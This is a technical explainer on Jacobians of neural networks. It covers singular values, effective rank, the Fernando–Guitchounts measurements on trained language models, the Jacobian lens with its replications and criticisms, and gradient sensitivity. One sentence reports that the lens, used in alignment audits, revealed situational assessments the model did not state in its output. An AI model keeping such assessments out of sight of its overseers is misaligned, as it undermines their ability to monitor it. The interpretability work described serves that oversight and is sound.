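In the toy network, the Jacobian from the inputs to the hidden layer is diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.01. The Jacobian from the hidden layer to the output is the row (0.0009, 0), because the slope of tanh(5·h1) at ±1 is 5·(1 − tanh²5) ≈ 0.0009. The product of the two Jacobians is again (0.0009, 0).

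### Singular values, eigenvalues and effective rank

A matrix turns the circle of all disturbances of length one into an ellipse, and the matrix's singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. The toy network's first Jacobian has singular values 1 and 0.01. A disturbance of x1 keeps its size, and a disturbance of x2 shrinks a hundredfold. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, here 100, is the condition number.

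An eigenvector of a matrix J is a nonzero vector v that J only scales, so that Jv = λv, and the scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. Eigenvalues can be complex numbers. For example, the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) rotates the plane by 90 degrees, so it maps no real direction onto itself, and its eigenvalues are ±i. Its singular values are both 1, which shows that the matrix preserves lengths but doesn't reveal the rotation.

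For a normal matrix, one whose eigenvectors are perpendicular, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. For a non-normal matrix, the two can differ greatly. The matrix A with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) turns the disturbance (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), even though both its eigenvalues are 0.5, which would suggest that disturbances halve at every layer. If ten layers in a row had this Jacobian, the disturbance would first grow tenfold, then shrink to about a fifth of its original size by the last layer. The growth across a single layer shows up in the singular values of A, which are about 10.02 and 0.025.

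Effective rank summarises how evenly a matrix spreads its stretching:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), with p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²,

where the σ_i are the singular values. Two equal singular values give 2, while 1 and 0.5 give 1.65. The toy network's 1 and 0.01 give about 1.001. For A the result is barely above 1, but replacing the 10 with zero leaves both eigenvalues at 0.5 and raises the effective rank to 2.

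Some papers don't square the singular values, which gives the small ones more weight (the toy value becomes 1.06), so their figures aren't comparable with the figures here.

The effective rank of a product also depends on whether the layers shrink the same directions. If two layers each keep the first coordinate and shrink the second tenfold, each has an effective rank of 1.06 and their product has an effective rank of 1.001. If the second layer instead shrinks the first coordinate tenfold and keeps the second, the product shrinks both coordinates tenfold and its effective rank is 2.

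### Signal propagation in random networks

Researchers first studied these products to find out why deep networks were hard to train. They commonly chose the initial random weights to keep the mean squared singular value of the input-output Jacobian near 1, so that gradients would neither vanish nor explode. But this rule still allows some disturbances to grow and others to shrink, because singular values of 1.4 and 0.2 also have a mean square of 1. Andrew Saxe and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, dynamical isometry, in which every singular value stays close to 1. For networks without nonlinear functions, they found that orthogonal initial weights (generalised rotations) achieve it and make the number of training epochs independent of depth, while independent Gaussian weights do neither.

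According to the survey *Optimization for deep learning* (2019), this benefit did not at first appear in nonlinear networks. In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017), Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues calculated the whole distribution of singular values of the Jacobian for very wide nonlinear networks. Sigmoid networks, whose activation function is S-shaped like tanh, can reach isometry with orthogonal weights but not with Gaussian ones. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) extended the calculation to networks with skip connections, where isometry is possible for any activation function. This calculation had to use singular values directly because the Jacobians are non-normal.

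*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) uses effective rank (the unsquared version) to explain what skip connections do. In a randomly initialised 48-block feedforward network without them, the effective rank of the Jacobian collapsed with depth. With a skip connection around every fourth block, it fell through the blocks but rose again at each skip, because the identity route passes its input on unchanged. Scaling down what each block adds preserves more rank, but routes through only a few blocks then dominate, and the network behaves more like a collection of shallow networks than a deep one. The rank at initialisation predicted which networks could learn to classify a standard set of small images. None of this theory covers how training changes the Jacobians.

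### Jacobians of trained language models

Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians for the trained models Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which have 32 layers each, and Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42. They ran 1,000 samples of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through each model and recorded the residual stream at the last token. For each sample, they computed one Jacobian at every layer, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for Llama and OLMo. They repeated this for OLMo at three checkpoints, including the untrained network, which they used as a null model.

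In Llama, the condition number was around a million in the first five layers, fell to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle, and rose again towards the end. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the sample-averaged Jacobians were complex. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers route information through rotations at every depth. The percentage is weak evidence for this, because a matrix of that size filled with independent Gaussian numbers has about 99% complex eigenvalues.

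To track non-normality, they compared the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions it sends them to. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 by chance. In Llama it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. They describe this as a shift from rotation to symmetry, but low overlap indicates non-normality, and a pure rotation is a normal matrix. In untrained OLMo the overlap was already 0.95 in the middle layers, and training lowered it to 0.65.

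Their measurements suggest that the skip connection does explain the rise, although they say it does not. Once they subtracted the identity, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every layer, while the share of the Jacobian's size due to the layer's own computation fell from 96% to 52%. Late layers therefore look symmetric mostly because they change the residual stream less.

The main result is that the effective rank falls when the layer Jacobians are multiplied together. In Llama, it drops from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for the whole stack. In Gemma, the whole-stack value is 5.9. In OLMo, it is about 326 at initialisation and about 42 after training, a factor of about eight, so the low rank is largely learned. The paper reports a drop of two orders of magnitude because it compares the whole trained stack with the last layer of the untrained network, which has an effective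 rank of about 4,006. The true factor may be larger than eight, because for most products the calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values, which probably lowered the 436 and the 326 much more than the small whole-stack values of the trained models.

The directions that one layer writes to most strongly have little overlap with the directions that the next layer amplifies. In Llama, the overlap is no greater than chance predicts. In trained OLMo, it is about twice chance, and nearly four times chance once the identity is removed, but still small in absolute terms.

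Fernando and Guitchounts also asked which coordinates the layers amplify. They grouped coordinates whose activations rise and fall together, then looked at the coordinates linked to several groups. In trained OLMo, layers amplified these bridging coordinates more than others in 24 of 32 cases, compared with none before training. Llama showed the same pattern in 16 layers, but the effect was reversed in 13 of Gemma's 42 layers. The differences are modest and depend on the stream's somewhat arbitrary axes.

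### Removing the non-normal part

A funnel could come from the eigenvalues, if a few are much larger than the rest, or from non-normality, as in the matrix A. Fernando and Guitchounts separated the two with the Schur decomposition, which writes any square matrix as

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*.

Here Q is a change of perpendicular axes (Q* reverses it), Λ holds the eigenvalues on its diagonal, and N has entries only above the diagonal. For A, Λ contains the two 0.5s and N contains the 10. Multiplying N by a dose c changes the non-normality without changing the eigenvalues. They applied the same dose at every layer, multiplied the altered matrices together, and recomputed the effective rank of the product.

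| Model | N removed (c = 0) | As trained (c = 1) | N doubled (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The trained values for Llama and OLMo differ slightly from the earlier 6.7 and 42. In untrained OLMo, the dose made almost no difference.

To test whether removing N raises the rank simply by making the matrices smaller, they replaced N with random numbers of the same total size. The effective rank still rose, to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the particular structure of N matters. In a second control, they kept N and the eigenvalues but chose the axes Q at random. Llama's rank stayed fairly low, at 16.5, but OLMo's rose to 305, so OLMo's funnel also depends on the trained axes.

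This is good evidence that non-normality narrows the funnel about sixfold. The paper's phrase "largely dissolves" is too strong for Llama, where an effective rank of 45 is still only about 1% of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. The experiment also consists only of matrix calculations on averaged Jacobians. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives small examples in which averaging flattens a steep spectrum or removes directions that every individual Jacobian preserves. Nobody ran a language model with its non-normal part removed, so the effect on its predictions is unknown.

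### What a single token leaves out

Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians, but for a slightly different network from the full model. They copied out each layer and fed it only the last token's activation, so that token's attention weight on itself was 1. In the full model, attention would mix in content from the rest of the text, and a disturbance could also change the attention weights. The MLP block in the copied layer therefore receives a different input, and its derivative is taken at a point that didn't occur in the full model.

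Even with the correct attention weights, these Jacobians would describe only one token position. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a disturbance at the last position can't reach the others, and the product of the Jacobians has the right form for that position only. But the model's input is the whole text, and most of it reaches the last position through attention. The measurement therefore doesn't establish that the network's sensitivity "to its own input" is confined to a few directions.

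The missing part could be large. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) proves that the rank of one layer's cross-token contribution is at most the number of attention heads times the size of each head. In Llama that is 32 × 128 = 4,096, the full width of the residual stream, so the limit doesn't restrict the rank. But including every token would take a lot of computation, because at this width one layer's full Jacobian for a 1,000-token text would have about 17 trillion entries. *Chaos in reason* (2026) also examines perturbations one sub-block at a time before following them through generated text.

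*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) kept attention in the calculation by using short texts and small models. It treated each layer of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M as a map on the whole stream of a 16-token text and estimated only the largest singular value, which doesn't require storing the full Jacobian. During training, the typical layer's largest stretch, relative to the growth of the stream itself, rose from about 2 to about 10 in Pythia-70M. The largest stretch of the whole six-layer stack, averaged per layer, rose only from about 2.4 to 3. Pythia-160M followed the same pattern. Individual layers become more sensitive, but the directions they stretch most line up less and less from one layer to the next. This agrees with the weak coordination between neighbouring layers in the larger models. The study doesn't test the funnel, because effective rank requires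 all the singular values.

Ostrow and colleagues computed complete Jacobians in context for four language models, from the middle block at one token to the last block at the next. A disturbance can pass between these positions only through attention. Their work shows that such measurements are feasible for selected pairs of positions, but nobody has yet repeated the whole-stack calculation this way.

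Fernando and Guitchounts cite Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, as independent support. Golden froze the attention weights, the rescaling factors and part of each activation function at their values for a given text. This turns the model into a linear map of very low rank that reproduces its output almost exactly. But the map holds only at that exact text and doesn't predict the effect of a disturbance, so the two studies measured different things even though their results agree. In the toy network with x1 = 1, for example, the frozen version would be y = 0.9999·h1, a slope of almost 1, whereas the true slope is 0.0009.

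### Does low effective rank limit what gets through?

In the toy network, the input-to-hidden Jacobian has an effective rank of about 1.001, yet the hidden layer retains full information about both coins. This contradicts Fernando and Guitchounts' interpretation of the funnel as an upper limit on how many independent features a forward pass can carry from the input to the prediction. Effective rank measures the relative size of disturbances, and without noise, even a small signal can be recovered perfectly.

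Ordinary rank doesn't impose the limit either. Suppose a layer outputs the single number x1 + 2·x2, where x1 and x2 are coin flips worth −1 or 1. Its Jacobian has rank 1, but the four combinations of flips give −3, −1, 1 and 3, so both bits can be recovered from the output. A layer can also respond along different directions for different inputs, so a few directions per input may add up to many across a dataset.

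Real networks behave similarly. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built an image classifier in which every layer before the final classification step is exactly invertible. It misclassified 26.7% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 24.7% for a standard ResNet. For a typical image, the largest 1,000 of the Jacobian's roughly 150,000 singular values accounted for 80% of the sum of their squares. Yet running the network backwards reconstructed the images with a relative error of about three parts in a million.

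Language models also keep more information about their prompts than their Jacobians suggest. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that standard transformers with smooth activation functions almost surely give different prompts different last-token activations, both at initialisation and after training by gradient descent. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. They also recovered exact prompts from one layer's activations at all token positions by trying candidate tokens until one matched. These results rule out a strict limit of seven features, though they don't show that later layers can easily use all of the information.

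The funnel describes the response to small random disturbances. If the disturbance is equally likely to point in any direction, the average squared change along each output direction is proportional to the square of that direction's singular value. An effective rank of 6.7 then means that most of the change lies along about seven directions. This helps predict which small errors will dominate the final stream. However, the product leaves out the final rescaling and the step that turns the stream into token scores, and these could give weight to directions that look negligible in the stream.

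### Sensitivity and information combined

Layers with the same mutual information can have different Jacobians. If the toy network stored the second coin as ±0.02 instead of ±0.01, the hidden layer would still hold 2 bits, but the Jacobian's smaller singular value would double.

Mutual information depends on the whole set of inputs, including the large jumps between them. The toy network's output carries one full bit about x1, although its slope is only 0.0009. Conversely, the function sin(100πx) has a slope of about 314 at both x = 1 and x = −1, but it equals zero at both points, so its output carries no information about a coin flip encoded as x = ±1.

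Adding noise connects the two measures. If a linear layer with singular values σ_i receives independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, and each output coordinate then gains Gaussian noise of standard deviation β, the mutual information is

I = ½ Σ log₂(1 + σ_i²/β²).

With the toy values of 1 and 0.01, the two directions carry about 3.3 and 0.007 bits when the noise is 0.1, and about 10 and 3.3 bits when the noise is 0.001. The effective rank is 1.001 in both cases.

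## The Jacobian lens: averaging Jacobians over many texts

A Jacobian describes a network's response near one input, so every text gives a different matrix. Averaging these matrices over many texts gives one matrix that describes a layer's typical effect on later layers. The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, uses this average to turn an activation from the middle of a language model into a ranked list of words. The lists often include intermediate results that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. But effects that differ from text to text can cancel out in the average.

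### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A transformer's last step rescales the final residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied this step to earlier layers, a method now known as the logit lens. It shows predictions forming gradually with depth, but it assumes that early layers use the same coordinates as the last one. The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first passes the activation through a linear correction trained separately for each layer to match the model's final output.

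Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the trained correction with an average Jacobian. For layer ℓ,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream at the last layer and position t′. The average covers all source positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts resembling the model's training text. Because t′ can be later than t, the lens includes effects that attention carries between positions, which the single-token Jacobians of Fernando and Guitchounts leave out. The readout is

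lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the model's own final rescaling. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. To see what one of its layers holds just before the answer:

1. Record the residual stream at that layer and the last token position.
2. Multiply it by the layer's J_ℓ, which converts it to the coordinates of the final layer.
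3. Rescale the result and multiply it by W_U to score every token.
4. Sort the tokens by score.

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of depth. Through roughly the first third of the model, none of the numbers 21, 42 and 49 ranks highly. The number 21 reaches the top of the list around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The calculation uses the numbers in the same order, and activation patching showed that the same depths matter for the answer.

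Each token w also has a direction at each layer, d_w = J_ℓᵀu_w, where u_w is the token's row of W_U, adjusted for the fixed part of the final rescaling. The larger the dot product between d_w and the activation, the higher the token ranks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that d_w is the direction in which a tiny push, applied equally in every context, raises the token's average score fastest, because the average of several gradients is the gradient of the average. This isn't guaranteed for any single context or for a large push.

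### How readouts change with depth

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, readouts from the first third of the layers are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. From about layer 38 to layer 92 they are coherent, and the same concept often stays near the top of the list across neighbouring tokens. When the prompt told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list at several of these layers. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next token in the sentence.

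The noise in early layers may arise because those layers don't yet hold anything the model could put into words, or because J_ℓ is a poor approximation when many layers separate layer ℓ from the output. In a test that does not use the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the input vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country's to the other's. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's activation and switched abruptly to the other's at some threshold. This is good evidence that processing changes at that depth, but it doesn't rule out earlier content that a better lens could read.

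### A small part of the activation with large effects

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so lens directions can together reproduce almost any activation. To measure what the directions account for, Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed activations from only a few at a time, with positive weights. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 directions improved the reconstruction more than random directions would. Together these explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

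To test whether this small part matters, they exchanged one concept for another. If V is the matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant", the amounts of each in the activation h are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V (the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square). The patched activation is

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c),

so everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step like this one, random swaps within a category produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

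Gurnee and colleagues also found concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that involve the concept. They split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder, then swapped each part separately. In one experiment, the model had to name an item it had chosen, and a swap succeeded if the substitute item entered the top five outputs. In the other, they swapped a concept that the model used as an unstated intermediate step, and a swap succeeded if the answer matching the substitute concept ranked first.

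| What was swapped | Naming an item | Unstated intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates held fixed | no effect | 6% |

The remainder contained about 93% of the variance in the naming experiment and 85–90% in the other. Some of the J-space's advantage is built in, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the output. This explains the naming result better than the result for intermediates, where the model never outputs the swapped word.

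Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to prompts asking different things about a country, a month, an animal or a number. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts, especially numbers, that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

The model can do some tasks without using the lens directions. When it was given a Spanish passage, swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed its answer when it was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

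Removing lens directions had similarly selective effects. The researchers deleted the activation's components along its ten strongest lens directions at each token position across a band of layers, sparing directions for tokens that the model was likely to output. The heaviest version cut accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate from near-perfect to near zero. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly declined, but summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

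Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space as a "global workspace", a term from a neuroscientific theory in which a few items become available to many brain processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and the measurements do not depend on this interpretation. They also used the lens in alignment audits, where readouts sometimes revealed assessments of the situation that did not appear in the model's output.

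### What averaging selects

J_ℓ is an average, so it may have properties that no individual forward pass has. For example, 90-degree rotations of the plane to the left and to the right both preserve length, but their average is the zero matrix. Ostrow and colleagues compared individual Jacobians from four open models with their averages and found that the singular values and main directions differed greatly.

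They then worked out which directions survive the averaging. Let K(c,τ) be the Jacobian in context c from an intermediate layer at one position to the last layer τ tokens later, and let v be a direction of length one. The length of the lens's response to v is

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

- The magnitude a(v) is the average length of K(c,τ)v. It is large when a disturbance along v grows through the layers and still affects tokens far ahead.
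- The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) is the fraction of that length that survives averaging over later positions within a context. It is 1 if the disturbance pushes every later position in the same direction. Ostrow and colleagues expect it to be high for a document's topic and low for something like word type, which changes from word to word.
- The context coherence ρ_c(v) is the fraction that then survives averaging over contexts. It is low if the same disturbance has different effects in different texts, for example because a prompt has announced that "today is opposite day".

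Suppose a disturbance changes the final layer by a vector of length 4 at every later position. Within each text, the vector points one way at three quarters of these positions and the opposite way at the rest, so its average over positions has length 2 and ρ_τ is 0.5. If that average points one way in three quarters of texts and the opposite way in the rest, ρ_c is also 0.5. The lens's response then has length 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.

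The formula follows from the definitions and would hold for any collection of matrices, so whether directions in real models differ in all three factors has to be tested. Ostrow and colleagues fitted lenses for one middle layer in each of the four models, using Wikipedia articles, and measured the factors on news, poems, contracts and other new text. All three factors fell steadily from the lens's strongest direction to its fiftieth, and lens directions were consistently more coherent than random ones. The directions in which activations vary most also had large magnitudes. In Qwen3-14B, their magnitudes matched those of the lens directions after the fifth direction, so magnitude alone doesn't distinguish the lens.

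In a more controlled test, they trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by three independent hidden states, each moving around a ring. They made some states last longer than others, rotate faster, or reverse their meaning according to a separate signal. These changes target magnitude, lag coherence and context coherence respectively. The lens ranked the states in the predicted order, apart from one training run in the rotation test. But a state that reversed half the time had a much higher context coherence than the zero the theory predicts.

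#### Why variance is a poor guide

None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with two directions. A disturbance along the first always has the same effect, while the effect of one along the second keeps changing sign, so averaging cancels the second effect and leaves the first. If the activations have variance β along the first direction and 1 along the second, the first direction explains β/(1+β) of the variance, which is about 1% when β is 0.01 and about 99% when β is 100. The Jacobians, and therefore the lens, are the same in both cases.

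If the toy network's output were 100·h2 instead of tanh(5·h1), the lens would select h2, which has only 0.01% of the hidden layer's variance. Averaging can therefore select low-variance directions in a network that has no workspace, so the J-space's share of under 10% is weaker evidence for a small, privileged workspace than it seems.

The singular values of the average Jacobian may still help pick out useful directions. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, kept the 1,536 strongest of 2,304 directions in the language model Gemma-2-2B. Activations reduced to these directions did better than the originals on one standard set of probing tasks. The researchers caution that the discarded directions may still carry meaning.

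#### Derivatives and regression

Another account, by Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treats the lens as an approximate regression. It connects J_ℓ to the best linear prediction of the output from the activation through Stein's lemma, by which the average derivative of a function equals the slope of its best linear fit when the inputs are Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues include terms for non-Gaussian and nonlinear deviations, so the disagreement is largely about how large those deviations are.

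The average derivative can be very different from the slope of the best linear fit. In the toy network, the best linear fit to the output has a slope of almost 1, but the average derivative is almost zero.

Gurnee and colleagues found that on prompts with unstated intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the final answer. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) suggests that this happens because regression also picks up whatever the model usually goes on to compute from a concept, while a derivative measures only the effect of slightly increasing the concept itself.

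### Replications and criticisms

Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the review at Anthropic's request and included a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual tests worked for both reading and swapping an intermediate word. The swaps that change which item the model names had a weak positive effect. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and Nanda thinks experimental error or a weaker model could be the reason.

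The result for unstated intermediates is harder to interpret because the direction for "France" may partly overlap with the one for "Paris", so swapping France for China could insert some of the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Sonnet 4.5 and found that swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests the two are separate steps. But in Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects this is because the questions were too easy and contained too many closely related pairs. The evidence for distinct intermediate steps therefore comes mainly from Anthropic's own models, although Nanda finds it convincing overall.

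Nanda also reports that much of the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from including later tokens. Versions restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's quantitative tests. The number of texts matters less. Ten prompts worked almost as well as 1,000, and even one gave respectable results, so much of the benefit may come from averaging over positions within a text.

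The Jacobian lens performed poorly in independent tests on GPT-2. One test compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium. Predicting the next token is not the lens's main purpose, and even in Sonnet 4.5 it does this poorly until the last few layers. But it also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is closer to what J_ℓ should capture.

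Fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text, where activations can be unusually large, improved the early-layer rankings about twentyfold, but not enough to outperform the logit lens. In a separate experiment on GPT-2 Medium, the average Jacobian gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix reduced this problem and made the Jacobian lens slightly better than the logit lens at one middle layer. These results show that the Jacobian lens isn't always an improvement, but they may not extend to larger models because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

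In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the more basic objection that the lens measures how strongly an activation disposes the model to say a word, so finding that the model can report what the lens picks out is close to circular. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens has some built-in relationship with verbal report. The objection has less force against the spider example, because the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that swapping in "ant" will change the number the model gives.

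Hoel also questions the division into early, middle and late layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the geometry of the lens directions changes abruptly between three blocks of layers, but Hoel cites an outside analysis that found no such sharp pattern in open models. When Nanda replicated the work on Qwen, the blocks were less distinct, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle. Gurnee and colleagues note that some models change more gradually, that sampling only 25 layers exaggerates the sharpness, and that they chose the late boundary partly after seeing the results. There is good evidence that readouts change with depth, but not that the three-part structure is universal.

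### What the lens can miss

An effect that depends on context can average to zero even when it determines the output. Suppose the toy network computed y = 100·h1·h2, which equals x1·x2. The derivative with respect to h1 would be x2, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and the derivative with respect to h2 would be +100 or −100 equally often. Both averages are zero, so the lens would show no effect, although the output depends entirely on the two coins and every individual Jacobian would show that dependence.

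Ostrow and colleagues propose variants for some of these cases. One weights later positions by a regular oscillation instead of equally, which picks out effects that change quickly from token to token. Another searches for directions with low context coherence, which could find those that depend on the surrounding text. They tested the first variant only on their small artificial task.

A model can also use information that does not appear in the readout. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, yet no character counts appeared in the lens. Swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the break. When the model was asked for the length of a line, number tokens appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

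The lens is also limited by the vocabulary, because it has one direction per token. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several pieces. Gurnee and colleagues found that "prompt injection" appeared as two separate words, so the reader had to connect them. They propose ways to derive directions for longer phrases, a problem that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also addresses.

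The concepts the lens can show therefore depend partly on how a model's designers divided text into tokens. Qwen's vocabulary includes a single token for the Chinese phrase meaning "what does it mean", and Nanda's team found it near the top of readouts for puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Pushing activations away from this and three similar tokens made the model less likely to recognise wordplay, though the team considers the result preliminary. With an English vocabulary that lacked such a token, the lens could not show the same concept in one entry, even if the model represented it the same way.

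## How much gradients change when the input or an activation changes

An average Jacobian doesn't show how the Jacobian varies from one input to the next. Second-order sensitivity measures this variation as the amount a gradient changes when the input or an activation changes. The same definitions apply to inputs and activations, but most of the experiments are on image classifiers and their input pixels.

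### Three ways to measure the change

Let f(x) be a score, such as the logit of the predicted class, and let H be its Hessian at x. The gradient's shift, about Hδ for a small change δ, is longest when δ lies along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value, |λ|max. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, use this eigenvalue to limit how far the gradient can move within a small distance r of x:

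‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ r·|λ|max.

This is an approximation, because the Hessian describes a single point and may itself change nearby. A Lipschitz constant covers a whole region. It is the smallest number L for which

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

for every pair of points in the region. If f is smooth throughout a ball, L is the largest |λ|max anywhere in that ball.

A more direct approach is to perturb the input and see what happens to the explanation. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the max-sensitivity of an explanation Φ as

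max ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ over all x′ within distance r of x.

When Φ is the gradient, this is at most r·L.

These measures require very different amounts of computation. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so its full Hessian has about 23 billion entries. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by H usually reveals the dominant direction, and so the largest eigenvalue, without building the full matrix. Each multiplication takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient. An exact Lipschitz constant requires a search of the whole region, which is impractical for a large network, and trying pairs of points gives only a lower bound. Max-sensitivity requires one explanation per sampled point. Random samples can miss the worst direction, so some researchers search for it deliberately, which takes many more steps.

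In the toy network, y = tanh(5·h1), and the measures give very different impressions:

| Quantity | At h1 = 0 | At h1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of y | 5 | 0.0009 |
| Second derivative | 0 | −0.009 |
| Max-sensitivity, r = 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.0016 |
| Max-sensitivity, r = 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The second derivative is zero at h1 = 0 because the slope peaks there, but a step of 0.1 lowers the slope from 5 to 3.9. At h1 = 1, only the search with radius 1 reaches the steep part of the curve. The slope's Lipschitz constant between −1 and +1, the maximum rate at which the slope changes in that range, is about 19.

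Max-sensitivity also depends on the explanation's scale, so doubling every score doubles the max-sensitivity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that differences in scale make explanation methods hard to compare. Scaling every explanation to length one solves this but discards any change in the gradient's size.

### Why ReLU networks are awkward

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions. Within a region the same neurons are active and each logit is a linear function of the input, so the logit's gradient is constant and its Hessian is zero. At a boundary a neuron switches on or off, and the gradient jumps.

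The Hessian doesn't measure these jumps in the gradient, because the second derivative doesn't exist at a boundary and is zero everywhere else. The gradient's Lipschitz constant L is infinite, because two points on either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close while their gradients differ by a fixed amount. Max-sensitivity stays finite, which is one reason Yeh and colleagues prefer it.

Limiting a model's first-order sensitivity, or how fast its output changes, doesn't limit the Lipschitz constant of its gradient. Wang and colleagues state that it does, but ReLU is a counterexample because its slope never exceeds 1 yet jumps from 0 to 1 when the input crosses zero.

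Log-probabilities do have a useful Hessian, because the softmax that produces them is curved even where the logits are linear. Wang and colleagues use a formula by Singla and colleagues,

H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ,

where p contains the class probabilities and the columns of W are the gradients of the logits. This captures only the softmax's curvature and still omits the jumps. It is also close to zero whenever the model is nearly certain of one class, however many boundaries lie nearby.

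#### Shattered gradients

Researchers first studied the jumps as a training problem. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues built untrained ReLU networks with one input, one output and 200 neurons per hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

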